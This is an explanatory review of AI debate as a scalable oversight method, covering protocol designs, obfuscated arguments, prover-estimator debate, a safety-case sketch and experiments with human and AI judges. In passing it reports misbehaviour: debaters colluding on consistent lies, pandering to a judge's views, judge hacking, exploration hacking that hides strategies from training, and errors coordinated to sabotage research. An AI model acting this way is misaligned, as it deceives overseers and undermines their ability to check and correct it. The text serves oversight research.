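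A debate can do harm even when the judge reaches the correct verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a speaker can often win with many different true arguments and may choose among them for other reasons. For example, a model that correctly argues that a drug works could cite only the trials that make one manufacturer look reliable. They analysed this problem in the 2023 debate with shared random numbers, where one speaker states a probability for each step and the judge overrules it only if it is off by more than a small tolerance. A speaker who shades every probability by less than that can still win, and the shading gradually reveals information unrelated to the question. The amount revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and doubling the shading roughly quadruples it. Holland and colleagues suggest having the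 opponent also look for small errors that keep leaning the same way, which limits the shading but gives the judge more work.

### Assigned or chosen sides

Irving and colleagues let both models choose their answers, so training never requires a model to argue for something false, whereas Bowman assigns the sides. After his talk, an audience member suggested something more like peer review, in which authors defend what they believe and reviewers look for weaknesses. Bowman replied that this works for people because we usually trust that they believe what they argue for. He doesn't want to assume that a model picks the side its evidence best supports. He compared the situation to a criminal trial, where everybody's motives are somewhat suspect.

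Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, give some support to his caution. They asked four models 300 moral and other contested questions, several times and in different words, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. They then described to each model a judge who was likely to disagree with it, and asked it to choose a side to argue. The models often switched to the side the judge would favour, but rarely switched when they were given no description of the judge. So if models can choose their sides, both may choose the answer the judge already favours, and neither will argue against it.

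When Carro and colleagues had the models argue both sides of each question, all four were more persuasive on the side they believed. This may be because lying convincingly is hard, but it could also reflect the judge's own opinions. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side in about 78 to 86% of repeated contests on a question, whoever was arguing. If it agreed with the debaters on most of these questions, they would have won more often on the side they believed even if they had argued both sides equally well. A different model compared individual arguments and rated those that went against the debater's own opinion as clearer and more relevant.

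If the effect is real, it favours what the debater believes, which isn't always the truth. Assigning sides would then help the judge on questions where the models are right, and hurt on questions where both models hold the same mistaken belief, because the debater defending the correct answer would argue without conviction.

### Rival answers or a proposer and a critic

The holiday debate has two rival answers, while the invoice dispute needs only a *proposer*, who states a total, and a *critic*, who looks for the error. Rival answers suit a question with a few options, but both may be wrong, in which case the judge can only choose the wrong answer that was defended better. A critic can reject a wrong answer without having a better one, so using a proposer and a critic suits long pieces of work such as a computer program or a proof.

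The critic also needs a reason not to attack sound work. In the invoice dispute, the critic has to name one place and loses if the figures there are right. Irving and colleagues would apply a similar rule to a proof thousands of pages long. The critic must name the *first* mistaken step and so accepts every step before it, which means a critic who is losing can't go back and dispute an earlier one.

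Speakers should also be able to say a question is too hard, but not so easily that they say it every time. Irving and colleagues would make them defend the claim. Suppose one speaker says a game can't be decided within 100 moves. The two then play, one trying to win quickly and the other to hold out. If the game ends within 100 moves, the claim fails.

Committing to an answer at the start matters a great deal, whatever the format. Irving and colleagues showed this with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that could see only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were random, it recognised 59.4% of the digits. In the debates, two programs that could see the whole picture took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the true digit and the other against it. When the dishonest program had to name a false digit in advance, the honest one won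 88.9% of the time. When it didn't have to, and any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for it, the honest one won 74.4% of the time. With four pixels, the honest program's win rates were 85.2% and 59.7%.

### Alternating or simultaneous turns

If speakers alternate, the last one can make a claim that the other has no chance to answer. In the digit experiment with six pixels and a named false digit, the honest program won 90.4% of the time when it went second and 87.4% when it went first. Carro and colleagues found a strong bias in favour of the second speaker in all but one of their model pairings.

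The speakers can instead write their statements at the same time and read each other's before the next round. This removes the advantage but delays every reply by a round, and the speakers still can't answer each other's final statements. The principal could also hold each debate twice with the order reversed, which would take twice as much of the judge's time. Kovařík and Carey suggest using the order as a test. If reversing it changes the speakers' rewards a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

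Speakers also behave differently when the reward depends on how much they win by. If only winning counts, a speaker who is behind has nothing to lose by gambling on a misleading argument. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could instead give a score between −1 and 1, so a gamble that worsens the average result also lowers the expected reward. The judge's task is then harder, because it includes deciding how much better one side did.

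### Letting the speakers resolve their disagreement

Opposition can also be unhelpful, because a debater who realises that the opponent is right has no reason to admit it. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, let the speakers change their minds. Two models that disagree read each other's arguments and look for the *crux*, the premise or step that their disagreement depends on. Each then updates its confidence and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model judges the result.

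Jiang and colleagues tested cooperation between models on 620 sets of answers to hard multiple-choice questions where two strong models had disagreed and one was right. The judge's accuracy averaged 62.1% when the models cooperated, compared with 49.2% when the same models had to defend their original answers in a debate. The researchers take this as evidence that cooperation helps a judge more than persuasion does.

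The comparison is less impressive than it looks. The debates were of no use to these judges, since one of the two answers was always right and tossing a coin would have given 50% accuracy. Reading separate arguments from the two models, with no interaction, gave 57.0%. A principal who knew which model in each pair was stronger and always took its answer would have been right 64.6% of the time, more often than with the cooperative method.

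The judge also had little influence on the results. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. If the models agreed on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap", the judge had no dissenting argument to consider. Jiang and colleagues also tried stronger judges with one pair of models. The cooperative method beat debate by 6.3 percentage points with the weakest judges, but lost to it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the stronger ones.

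Jiang and colleagues assume that the speakers are broadly honest, and their experiment did not reward the models for their answers. If developers trained models with a method like theirs and rewarded them for agreeing, the easiest way to earn the reward might be to agree on something false. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but rejected the idea because nobody can define honesty in advance, so two models could collude on consistent lies.

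## Handling explanations that are too long or tangled to check

Repeatedly halving a dispute to find the error doesn't work if a debater knows that the opponent's conclusion is false but can't say where the reasoning goes wrong. Researchers at OpenAI ran into this problem in 2019, when they tested debate with human debaters.

### How dishonest debaters won

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about short, tricky questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. One question asks whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They set the bar this high because they wanted honesty to have a large and obvious advantage,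 not just a statistically detectable one.

At first, the debaters wrote free text. Judges' verdicts were unreliable, even when the judges were clever and motivated and spent about an hour on a debate. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them, then changed the subject by asking their own. Judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer. A dishonest debater could also break the problem down in a misleading way and then say only true things within that framework.

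The researchers responded by narrowing the dispute each round. Each debater supported their position with two to four short claims, the opponent objected to some of them, and the next round dealt with a single disputed objection. The judge's verdict on the last and smallest dispute decided the whole debate. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update*, from December 2020, lists further tactics and the rules the team adopted against them.

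| Dishonest tactic | Rule against it |
|---|---|
| Evading questions and changing the subject | Each round deals with one disputed claim |
| Making true claims that mislead when taken together | The opponent may dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Asking the same question repeatedly so that the debate never ends | A debater pays part of their score to choose the next claim |
| Overstating how certain a claim is | A proper scoring rule replaces wins and losses |
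| Using a phrase in two senses | The opponent may question a copy of the debater |

If only winning counts, debaters benefit from overstating their certainty. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest one says 99.99%. The dishonest debater's figure looks better in 98 cases out of 100. Under the logarithmic rule, the dishonest debater scores only 0.02 more than the honest one in each of those cases and 5.3 less in each of the other two, so the honest debater scores higher on average.

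### Questioning a copy

Debaters had only 250 characters for an argument, which left room for ambiguity. In one debate, the dishonest side argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air inside it. The displacement of the ice alone increases, but this doesn't make the water spill over, because the air no longer displaces any water. The displacement of the ice and air together doesn't increase. The dishonest debater could use whichever meaning suited the step being challenged.

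*Cross-examination* takes away this freedom. The honest debater questions a copy of the opponent, saved just after the opponent made the statement. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it can't know which step is under attack. If it says that "the iceberg" means the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the conclusion that the water spills over. If it says that the phrase includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that the displacement increases. If several copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes none of the judge's time until a debater quotes an answer.

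Copying a language model as it was earlier in a debate only requires removing the later messages from its input. For human debaters, Barnes and colleagues suggested but had not tried teams of two, in which one partner stays out of the room and later answers from the other's notes. Their alternative relied on good faith. If an answer surprised the questioner, the debaters would return to the original statement, agree on its meaning and replay the debate from there.

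In theory, if the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to a larger class called NEXP, which includes questions whose written proofs may be exponentially long. Barnes and colleagues also suspected that the game has no equilibrium. A debater gains by being unpredictable to its opponent but must give the same answers as its own copies, and it can't do both if the opponent is a copy of the same model.

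### Flaws that nobody can find

Cross-examination doesn't help when even the person making an argument doesn't know where it goes wrong. Barnes found this out by playing both sides in a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water further. Without friction, they had to squirt equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual-motion machine. But the dishonest side could argue from Bernoulli's principle (pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster) that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt further. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

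In what Barnes and Christiano call an *obfuscated argument*, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither can locate the error. As far as the researchers could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they had been using.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and its conclusion follows only if every step is sound. Ten steps are flawed, but nobody knows which. A judge who checks one step at random has a 99% chance of finding it sound. The table shows the chance that the judge finds no flaw after checking more steps, both for this argument and for one with a single flawed step.

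| Steps checked | No flaw found, 10 flawed steps | No flaw found, 1 flawed step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 35% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 50% |

A patient judge could check every step of a 1,000-step argument, but no judge could find ten flawed steps among a billion. Letting the speakers choose where to look doesn't help, because an honest speaker who can't tell which half is wrong has to guess each time the argument is split in half, and ends up at a random step.

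The honest speaker can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a liar can say the same about a sound 1,000-step argument. If the rules require the critic to find the mistake, a liar using an obfuscated argument wins 99 debates in 100. If the critic can win without finding it, long arguments lose even when they are sound. Debate rests on the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than sustaining one, but an obfuscated argument makes refuting the lie harder.

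Heavily penalising a speaker whenever a rare flaw is found would work only with a nearly perfect judge. Suppose the judge recognises every flaw but also rejects 1% of sound steps by mistake. A sound argument then fails 1% of random checks, while an obfuscated argument with one flaw per 100 steps fails about 2%, so honest speakers would receive the heavy penalty half as often as dishonest ones. When Barnes and Christiano mapped out honest arguments, they found that the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about the final claims to favour the honest side, which they considered probably unreasonable.

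Constructing such an argument doesn't take much skill. Suppose a liar has to defend a false claim F. The liar picks a claim A that nobody can settle and that is as likely to be true as false, then asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these assertions is false. If A is true, the false one is "if A, then F"; otherwise it is A. The liar can support each assertion with another pair built in a similar way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, only one of which is false, and even the liar doesn't know which.

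Another example is a debate over whether a long number is prime. A standard test can show that the number is not prime without finding its factors. A liar can still argue that it is prime by dividing the range of possible factors into intervals and claiming that none of them contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but finding it may be as hard as factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, because the honest speaker could explain why nobody can find the false claim. They worry more about obfuscated arguments in ordinary language, which can look just like honest ones.

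Honest arguments can also be long. Researchers mapped out two, and each already had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written down. An expert often knows an answer from experience and needs many more steps to justify it to a layperson than to reach it. So a judge can't reject an argument just because it is complicated or differs from how the speaker reached the answer.

This evidence comes from a small team's attempts to construct such arguments, and the team hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. But the logical construction shows that the problem isn't limited to physics. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough that the judge can search it for a single flaw, or robust enough that it would be wrong only if it had many flaws.

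### Writing out every step

*Doubly-efficient debate*, the 2023 design by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, keeps arguments in a form that a critic can search for flaws. The proposer writes out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge one at a time, and the judge looks only at the step the critic disputes. A critic facing the 1,000-step argument would go through the steps until it recognised a flawed one. The honest side's work grows only slightly faster than the length of the argument.

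Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The proposer searches for studies, leaves out those with clear flaws in their methods, and combines the rest. For each study it leaves out, it quotes the relevant text and gives the probability that a person would call the study flawed. If it gives 75% and the critic disputes this, the organisers ask human raters about that one study. The proposer wins if close to 75% of them call it flawed, and the critic wins otherwise.

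The number of ratings required grows with *K*², where *K* is a limit on how much small errors can add up, and doesn't depend on the length of the argument. If the probability behind every human judgement changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer must change by at most *K* points. The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict can bring that as close to 100% as needed.

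The number of ratings needed can be very large, even though it doesn't increase as the argument grows. For *K* = 1, the protocol in the paper needs about 20 million ratings to test whether the proposer's probability is within about 1 in 600 of the truth. A practical version would have to be much less precise.

The more basic limitation is that the proposer has to write everything out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument people can judge may be far too long to produce, even when the model has a short version that only an AI system can judge. Splitting the question into smaller ones and exploring only some of them avoids writing out the long version, but it brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments. Doubly-efficient debate also assumes that the speakers can predict human judgements very accurately. In its proof, those judgements are the standard of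 truth, so the method gives no protection if people are consistently wrong about certain kinds of question.

### Putting probabilities on the parts

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) go back to splitting questions but no longer require the critic to find the flaw. One model, the *prover*, answers a question and splits it into parts. The other, the *estimator*, only has to say how likely each part is to be true.

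1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator states the probability of yes. The prover is more likely to earn a small initial reward the more probable the estimator considers its answer.
2. The prover splits the question into a few parts that together settle it. It also bets on whether the estimator's probability was too high or too low, or declines to bet.
3. The estimator states probabilities for the parts, and these imply a new probability for the whole. If the new figure differs from the old one in the direction the prover bet on, the prover earns the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses the difference.
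4. The prover chooses one part, and the two models repeat steps 2 and 3 with it. At the last level, a human judgement takes the place of the new probability.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains from its bets, and the stakes rise from one level to the next.

In the obfuscated argument, the parts are its 1,000 steps. The estimator gives each step a 99% chance of being sound and treats the conclusion as false because ten steps must be flawed. These estimates are consistent, and the estimator can make them without locating any of the flaws. The prover can choose a step and bet that 99% is too low, but it doesn't know which steps are sound, so it gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, an average of zero. It also gets no initial reward, because the estimator gave its conclusion no chance of being true.

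A dishonest estimator could use the same numbers against a sound argument. The honest prover can win a bet on any step, because every step is sound, but it earns only 0.01 even if the estimator was completely wrong about the conclusion. The protocol therefore works only for arguments that satisfy a *stability* condition. If the estimator's probability for each part is off by at most *ε*, the chance of getting the whole wrong must be at most *ρε*, for some fairly small number *ρ*.

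Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works, and the question is whether most studies do. Critics would have to overturn at least 50 of the 200, or one in four, to remove the majority. So if each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, and *ρ* is 4. A proof might have 1,000 steps that all have to hold. If each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, it could be certain that exactly one of them is wrong. The proof would then fail, so *ρ* is 1,000.

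The paper proves two guarantees. If the prover can answer every part correctly and has a stable way to split the question, it can earn at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on average by being honest, where *d* is the number of levels, no matter how powerful the estimator is. For any strategy a dishonest prover follows, some estimator can limit its average earnings to about that amount times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. This estimator needs somewhat more computing power than the prover but doesn't need to solve the problems hidden in the argument.

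Only the guarantee for honest provers needs stability. The protocol may reject a sound but unstable argument, but the estimator can still defeat false arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider wrongly rejecting an argument the safer error. They suggest that a model could prove mathematical claims in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and use debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. A model that writes software could make its case stable by supplying enough tests that no single one is decisive.

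The guarantees cover only average rewards over many questions, so the verdict on any particular question may still be wrong. The difference in reward between honest and dishonest provers is also small. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, it is about 1/256, which would make training slow. The bound on the estimator's work contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts in each split. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. The proof that a good estimator exists constructs one using the correct answers, so training would have to find one some other way.

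The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three of its authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found the error and corrected it with a new definition in the July 2026 version.

### Questioning a single model

A judge may be able to check a robust argument without a second model. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two models of equal ability, at least one of them truthful, and that these conditions may not hold. In their alternative, one model carries out a long computation that relies on many human judgements, and the judge checks a few of those judgements at random. This works if the conclusion stays the same when a small fraction of the judgements are wrong.

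For example, if the conclusion survives errors in up to 1% of the judgements, it can be false only when more than 1% of them are wrong, and about 300 random checks would then find an error with 95% probability. The model must also be unable to change its answers after the judge reveals which ones will be checked, so in one version of the scheme it first sends checksums, which are short numbers calculated from all its answers. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no scheme with a single speaker can cover every computation of this kind. If the conclusion depends on every judgement being right, the judge has to check them all.

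Chen and colleagues treat human judgements as correct by definition, but Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study a person who questions one model and may make mistakes while checking its answers. An *interactive proof* is a procedure in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover, then accepts or rejects its claim. Zhang and colleagues work out when a person's questioning gives a guarantee similar to that of an interactive proof.

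The claim must stay fixed during the questioning, and every check that counts as evidence must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model says. Let *q* be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly, and *c* the lowest probability that the person carries it out correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

$$\bar q = 1-c(1-q).$$

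The person keeps a running total that starts at 1 and divides it by *q̄* after every passed check. To have at most a 5% chance of accepting a false claim, they accept the claim only when the total reaches 20. They reject it after one failed check, or when they run out of time. The guarantee against false claims holds for any model, however it adapts its answers. The guarantee for true claims holds only if the model usually gives adequate answers and the person usually checks them correctly.

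Suppose a model draws up a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The schedule must meet 100 requirements, such as not putting a speaker in two rooms at once, and the organiser checks one at random each time. If the schedule has a conflict, a correct check has at least a 1% chance of exposing it. If the organiser checks correctly 90% of the time, *q̄* is 0.991, and the organiser needs 332 passed checks before accepting the schedule. Checking all 100 requirements once would be quicker. An obfuscated argument with one flawed step in 1,000 would take about 3,000 random checks, even for a person who never made a mistake.

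Random checks are much more useful if each one covers the whole claim. To test a claimed product of two large tables of numbers, a person can multiply both sides by a random column of zeros and ones. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time, so it passes all five of five tests at most about 3% of the time. Under Zhang and colleagues' assumptions about human error, a person who recalculated the whole product could accept a wrong one 6.2% of the time, compared with 3.3% for the five tests. The result depends on those assumptions, since they didn't measure anyone's error rate. Halving the assumed mental effort of the full calculation would lower its error rate to 3.4%.

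They also ran simulations in which one language model questioned another, without prescribed checks or a running total. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was told to defend wrong answers to 198 graduate-level science questions. Haiku accepted 12 of them, or 18 when Sonnet was also told that its questioner was a smaller model. On 513 harder questions, where Sonnet was not told to deceive, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers but only 25% of its right ones. So questioning can be worse than useless if the judge can't meaningfully check the answers.

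### From a sound debate to an honest model

Even a debate in which honesty is the best strategy doesn't guarantee that a trained model will be honest. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, sketched one for an AI agent that does AI research after training by prover–estimator debate. The agent works in an offline datacentre, for example for 12 hours at a time, and sends back a research paper. The operators then reset the datacentre. The safety case needs four claims:

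1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the game.
2. At such an equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. This share stays small while the agent is in use.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

A proof about debate mainly supports the second claim. The first may fail because of *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies during training so that training won't reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a strong counter-argument that it doesn't want people to know about. Training would then appear complete even though the debater hadn't reached its best strategy. UK AISI has several ideas for detecting this, such as keeping one debater fixed while training the other further, and checking whether the fixed debater's reward drops. But it knows of no reliable method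 yet, and calls this a major gap.

The claim about wrong answers also depends on assumptions about the questions and the judge. UK AISI compares the debate with an imaginary process that follows every possible argument and counter-argument and asks a simulated human judge about each. Debate is supposed to reach nearly the same answers with much less work, so the imaginary process has to give the right answers, and small changes in probabilities must not overturn them. The sketch gives no evidence yet that real research questions are this stable. Training should average out random mistakes by the judge, but not a bias that many people share. Prover–estimator debate also has no cross-examination, so a prover could define a term differently in different parts of an argument, as the debater in the iceberg example did.

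To keep the error rate low once the agent is in use, developers would keep running debates about its answers and actions and retraining it on the results. Retraining doesn't undo errors the agent has already made, so the agent has to work in a setting where a few errors do little damage. Suppose it takes 2,000 actions in a run and 1% of them are wrong. UK AISI would assume that all 20 errors work together and do as much harm as possible. The run is acceptably safe only if sabotaging the research would take many more than 20 bad actions and the agent can't coordinate with itself across runs.

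The argument doesn't work where a single error could be disastrous. UK AISI hopes to extend it by having the agent propose many actions and holding a debate about them before it carries one out, but expects this to solve only part of the problem. It judged that the safety case as a whole was not yet strong, even for research in a sealed datacentre.

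## Choosing the judge: people, AI models and panels

Most of these schemes reward speakers for moving a judge, so the judge's errors affect which behavior is rewarded. Errors that a speaker can exploit do more harm than random ones. A judge who picks the wrong side in 30% of debates at random still rewards honesty, because the honest speaker wins 70% of the time and neither speaker can influence which debates go wrong. A judge who always trusts the speaker with the more technical vocabulary might also be right 70% of the time, but a speaker who notices the habit can win without being right. Researchers call winning approval through the judge's errors *judge hacking*. A crude example comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), in which a model learned during training to announce that the judge was convinced. A principal choosing a judge therefore needs to know what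 the errors depend on as well as how common they are.

### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both people and AI models as judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic airliners. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The study involved 507 people across five experiments. In the main experiment, each person chose a statement, read one debate about it and chose again. About half began with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic airliners never existed.

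| What people did | Right before | Right after | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Questioned a single consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |

Debate clearly improved people's answers, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages imply that the debate group had 92 people and the consultancy group 80. The debate group started ten points lower, so some of its improvement may be a recovery from an unlucky start. The two groups finished about nine points apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

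The second row tests whether a debate corrects the general belief behind a mistake. For example, somebody who learns from a debate that supersonic airliners existed should also do better on a question about a supersonic crash. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over, because the two debate groups finished within a point of each other. But the improvement on related questions was not statistically significant, and the difference between the groups had a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the benefit could have carried over fully or not at all.

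Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose judges who already held strong views. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Both groups judged whether claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim for three rounds, citing sources and answering the judge's questions. In consultancy sessions, a single copy argued for one answer, which was right in about half the sessions.

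Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate's lead over consultancy was 15.2 points among people with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 points among sceptics, and the smaller lead was not statistically significant. Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points. The leads differed because consultancy lowered the mainstream group's accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% and raised the sceptics' from 59.3% to 64.3%. The published version adds claims about climate change and puts debate's overall lead at 4 to 10 points, depending on the subject.

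The harm from consultancy came from consultants who argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often judges finished with the right one.

| The consultant argued for | Judges who began right | Judges who began wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 89.6% | 74.7% |
| The wrong answer | 49.3% | 18.9% |

Consultants arguing for a false answer persuaded about half of the judges who initially had the right answer to abandon it. People with mainstream beliefs switched from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates. Debate also made people's confidence more accurate, with a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.231, compared with 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always says they are 50% confident scores 0.25, which is better than people did after consultancy.

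### Slanted presentation

The debaters in those experiments were copies of one model with the same instructions, so neither side had an advantage in style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave one side such an advantage on purpose. They used four short detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and both had to keep to the facts of the story. In the slanted versions, one side's arguments appealed to one of four biases:

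- *anchoring*, or giving too much weight to what one hears first
- *verbosity bias*, or taking length for quality
- *pro-jargon bias*, or taking technical language for expertise
- *fallacy oversight*, or failing to notice faulty logic

The slant helped the culprit's accuser in half of these versions and the innocent suspect's accuser in the other half. This let the researchers separate the effect of the slant from the effect of being right.

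Each of 369 people judged one debate. Slanted presentation moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual biases ranged from 7.1 points for fallacy oversight to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant alone. The experiment therefore shows that slanted presentation as a whole affects people, but it doesn't establish which kind has the largest effect.

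Liu and colleagues had also screened the debates. Six AI models judged each slanted version, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model switched to the slanted side and none switched away from it. Unscreened debates would probably have moved people less. But training a model to win debates also selects for whatever persuades its judge, and does so for much longer than this screening did.

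In this experiment, the slant influenced judges more than the truth did. Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when that side spoke second, or about 52% overall. That is about two points better than chance, while the side favoured by the slant did nearly nine points better than chance. Speaking first may have helped even more, since judges chose the first speaker about 60% of the time. However, Liu and colleagues kept the same speaking order in every version of a story, and with only four stories, the first speakers may have had more suspicious-looking suspects to accuse. In the earlier experiment on debaters' own beliefs, an AI judge favoured the second speaker.

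Warning judges about slanted arguments might help. The 88 people who correctly identified the slanted side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everybody else. But they identified it after giving their verdict, and people who have just voted against a side may be more likely to call it slanted. Giving judges a checklist of what to look for might also help, since people whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for others. Nobody has yet tested whether a checklist would make judges more accurate, and the advantage may have arisen because physical clues happened to solve these particular stories.

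### When the judge knows what the AI thinks

In debate experiments, the judge usually doesn't know which answer the model would give if asked directly, but judges outside experiments often know or can guess. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people see the model's answer and know that the AI is right most of the time but not always.

In the first of two experiments, 192 people each answered four questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question an older OpenAI model whose direct answer was right on three of the four. Talking to the model raised their accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by accepting its answer every time. Half the participants first read arguments the model had written for both answers. They were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, but the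 difference was not statistically significant. Reading both arguments did make people more accurate on the questions where the model was wrong.

People had much more time in the second experiment. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each judged GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes per question looking for evidence online. Half of them also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written. The list didn't help. People with it were right 73% of the time, and people without it 74%. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers than before, even when the answers were wrong. The same was true of participants who could earn a $15 bonus for every question they got right.

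Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and believe evidence that supports what one already thinks. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements, and a person who checks only those may become more confident in the conclusion without having checked the mistake. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer and were also right 73% of the time. Two of the ten did better than all 106 people in the main experiment, but two others did worse than nearly all of the 106.

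An earlier experiment was more encouraging, because people working with a model did better than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that on factual questions, people did worse when they had longer conversations with the model. They suspect that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. That works as long as people know things the model doesn't, so it will work less well as models learn more. They also caution that their results cover only simple methods and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general.

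### Why the results differ

Rahman and colleagues found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy, while Recchia and colleagues found no overall gain from showing people both sides. Much of the difference comes from how often the single adviser was right. Rahman and colleagues' judges were right in about 84% of sessions with a consultant who argued for the right answer, and in about 37% with one who argued for the wrong answer. If the consultant is right half the time, judges are right about 61% of the time, well below the 70.1% they reached after debates. If the same consultant were right 75% of the time and people responded in the same way, judges would be right about 72% of the time, slightly better than with debate. The two methods would do equally well if the consultant were right about 70% of the time.

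So a principal who knows that a model is honest and usually right may gain nothing from a debate. Debate can still help a principal who doesn't know this, because it limits the damage when the model is wrong. The first of Recchia and colleagues' experiments fits this pattern, since reading both arguments helped on exactly the questions the model got wrong.

Debate can improve a judge's accuracy even if slanted presentation sways the judge. If both debaters slant their arguments equally, the effects may largely cancel, and the judge can still learn from the evidence. Accuracy suffers most when only the dishonest debater does it. Even when the effects cancel, part of the reward is for style, so training on it teaches models to be persuasive as well as right.

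### AI models as judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same kind of debates to AI judges. The table shows how often models that were not told what to believe chose the true statement.

| Judge | Before the debate | After | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
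| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Debate made GPT-5.2 a more accurate judge and Gemma, a small open model, a much less accurate one. Claude Sonnet 4 also lost accuracy in debate, though the loss was not quite statistically significant. In consultancy, where the judge hears only one speaker, its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6%, a statistically significant loss. Its results therefore don't show that debate is worse for it than consultancy.

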